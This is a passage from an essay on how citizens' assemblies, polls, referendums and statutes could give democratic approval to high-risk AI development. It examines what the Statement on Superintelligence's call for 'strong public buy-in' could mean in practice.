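| SCoPEx committee | Members appointed by Harvard | Nothing, though the team followed the advice | 0 |
| Landemore's global constitution | AI users, then people in assemblies | Nothing a court could enforce | 1 |
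| Frazier's Council | 100 Americans chosen by lot | Federal purchasing | 4 for purchasing, 0 for whether to build a model |

The levels show who holds power, but not how well they use it. Ovadya and colleagues point out that Meta's Oversight Board reaches Level 4 for its binding rulings on individual Facebook posts, although Meta did not design it to represent the public. They also warn against giving binding power to a process whose participants are poorly informed or easy to manipulate.

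They think the case for handing over a decision is stronger if the decision affects outsiders, if those outsiders can't opt out, and if the stakes are high enough to justify the cost. An extinction-level risk meets all three, yet none of the processes in the table would give the public binding power to refuse such a risk.

### Who sets the question?

Lovely complains that Anthropic's participants could not question whether to build Claude. The same complaint applies to many assemblies, since whoever pays for one usually chooses the question, the experts and the date. Even Frazier's Council would learn about AI from materials that industry experts had helped prepare, and the companies would have written some of the constitutions it chose from.

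Sponsors can also ignore an assembly's recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter," but then rejected some, and parliament weakened others. In *Europe's Tide of Citizen Assemblies*, Youngs (2026) finds that such participation is now well established in Europe but must enter a radically new phase to have more far-reaching effects.

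Defenders reply that these are design faults. An independent organization can run the assembly, the public can add questions by petition, and the sponsor can promise beforehand to carry out the result. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2026), in *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate*, add that ordinary public hearings often reward the loudest voices or come after officials have effectively decided. They helped run an assembly in New York on reusing data during the Covid-19 pandemic, and found that residents could handle technical and ethical questions given enough time and support.

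That answers the worry that ordinary people know too little to judge. It also suggests that an assembly's approval would be much better evidence of informed opinion than a company's sales. But the company asking for permission should not choose the question put to the assembly.

### People who were never selected

Even a well-designed assembly leaves out nearly everyone. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a binding assembly would ask other citizens to defer to it blindly. Its members resemble the public at the start. After weeks of study, many have changed their minds, as intended, but the public has not heard what persuaded them. If 60 of 100 members accept a one-in-ten-thousand yearly risk of catastrophe, a citizen who still rejects that risk has no reason to think the majority speaks for her.

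Ireland's referendums show that a citizens' assembly and the electorate can disagree. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalizing abortion, and the following year 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In 2024, however, voters rejected by large majorities two amendments on the family and care that had grown out of a later assembly's work. The government had changed some of that assembly's wording, so the 2024 votes were an imperfect test, but they suggest that officials can't assume the public would approve what an assembly recommends.

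Defenders reply that citizens defer to legislators too, and rarely read the evidence that a committee hears. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore argues that selection by lot is democratic in its own way, because everyone has the same chance to serve and nobody needs money or fame to get a seat. This is a fair criticism of elections. But an American adult's chance of joining any one of Frazier's Councils would be about one in 2.7 million, and people who disliked a Council's decision could not vote its members out. Legislators have a reason to explain their decisions to voters, because voters can try to remove them.

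Lafont thinks assemblies can help by challenging a majority or by warning the public about a problem it has neglected. This suggests that an assembly should find it easier to justify pausing an activity that risks catastrophe than allowing it, since a legislature can lift a mistaken pause but can't undo a catastrophe.

An assembly could also do work that engineers can't. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, a forum post, suggests that citizens set limits in advance for officials who may have to act quickly in an emergency, and later review whether those officials acted legitimately. An assembly could similarly recommend the highest risk the public should accept, as Rees wanted for physics experiments. A legislature could then vote on that limit and give a regulator the power to enforce it.

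In 1977, a citizen board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied recombinant DNA research, and the elected city council made the decision. The board's months of work gave councilors better reasons for their decision, and residents could vote against councilors who used those reasons badly. An unelected assembly can authorize a catastrophic-risk activity only if an accountable body has given it that power and can take it back. Otherwise, it can only advise a legislature.

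### What would count as "strong public buy-in"?

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, also makes public agreement a condition for developing superintelligence. It calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build and control superintelligence safely and there is "strong public buy-in." More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complains that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent."

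The Statement reverses the executive's default. Under a ban, companies could no longer continue just because the public was silent. They would have to wait for something like Lazar and Pascal's democratic greenlight. But the Statement doesn't say how anyone would know that the public had bought in.

The easiest test would be a majority in an opinion poll. A comment on plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, quotes a survey in which 64 percent of respondents thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a newsletter article, describes this as 64 percent agreement with the Statement. But the survey question was about safety, so the result doesn't show what share of the public would have to agree before the ban ended.

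Poll results also depend heavily on wording. Hendrix compares five American polls from 2026, each with a different question, in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. If "strong" meant 60 percent, the choice of wording could decide whether the ban ended. Sampling error could also decide it. If true support for lifting the ban was 58 percent, about one in ten polls of 1,000 people would still find at least 60 percent, so a company that paid for ten polls would have roughly a 65 percent chance of getting at least one result it could use.

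A referendum would avoid this problem, because there would be one official question and one count. Voters would also know that their answer had consequences, as Austrians did when they voted on Zwentendorf. But they could only answer yes or no, and someone would have to write the question. "Should companies be allowed to build superintelligence?" would set no terms. It would be better to ask voters whether to approve a law that named the permitted systems, the inspectors and the conditions for stopping. The United States has no procedure for a binding national referendum, so it would probably have to amend its constitution first. Even if Americans then voted yes, people in other countries would not have agreed.

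A statute could set detailed terms, and Congress could change them later. It also fits the Statement best in one respect, because if Congress had banned superintelligence by law, lifting the ban would normally require another law, and a poll would not be enough. But a statute alone would not prove public buy-in, since legislators sometimes pass laws that most voters dislike, especially after heavy lobbying. If Congress lifted the ban while 70 percent of Americans opposed doing so, the companies would have legal permission, but the signatories could rightly say that their condition had not been met.

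The most sensible reading therefore combines a statute with evidence of public support. Congress could write the ban to require that any bill to lift it first go to a citizens' assembly and take effect only after at least two national elections. A later Congress could repeal those requirements, but it would have to do so openly, and voters could ask why it did not want to wait.
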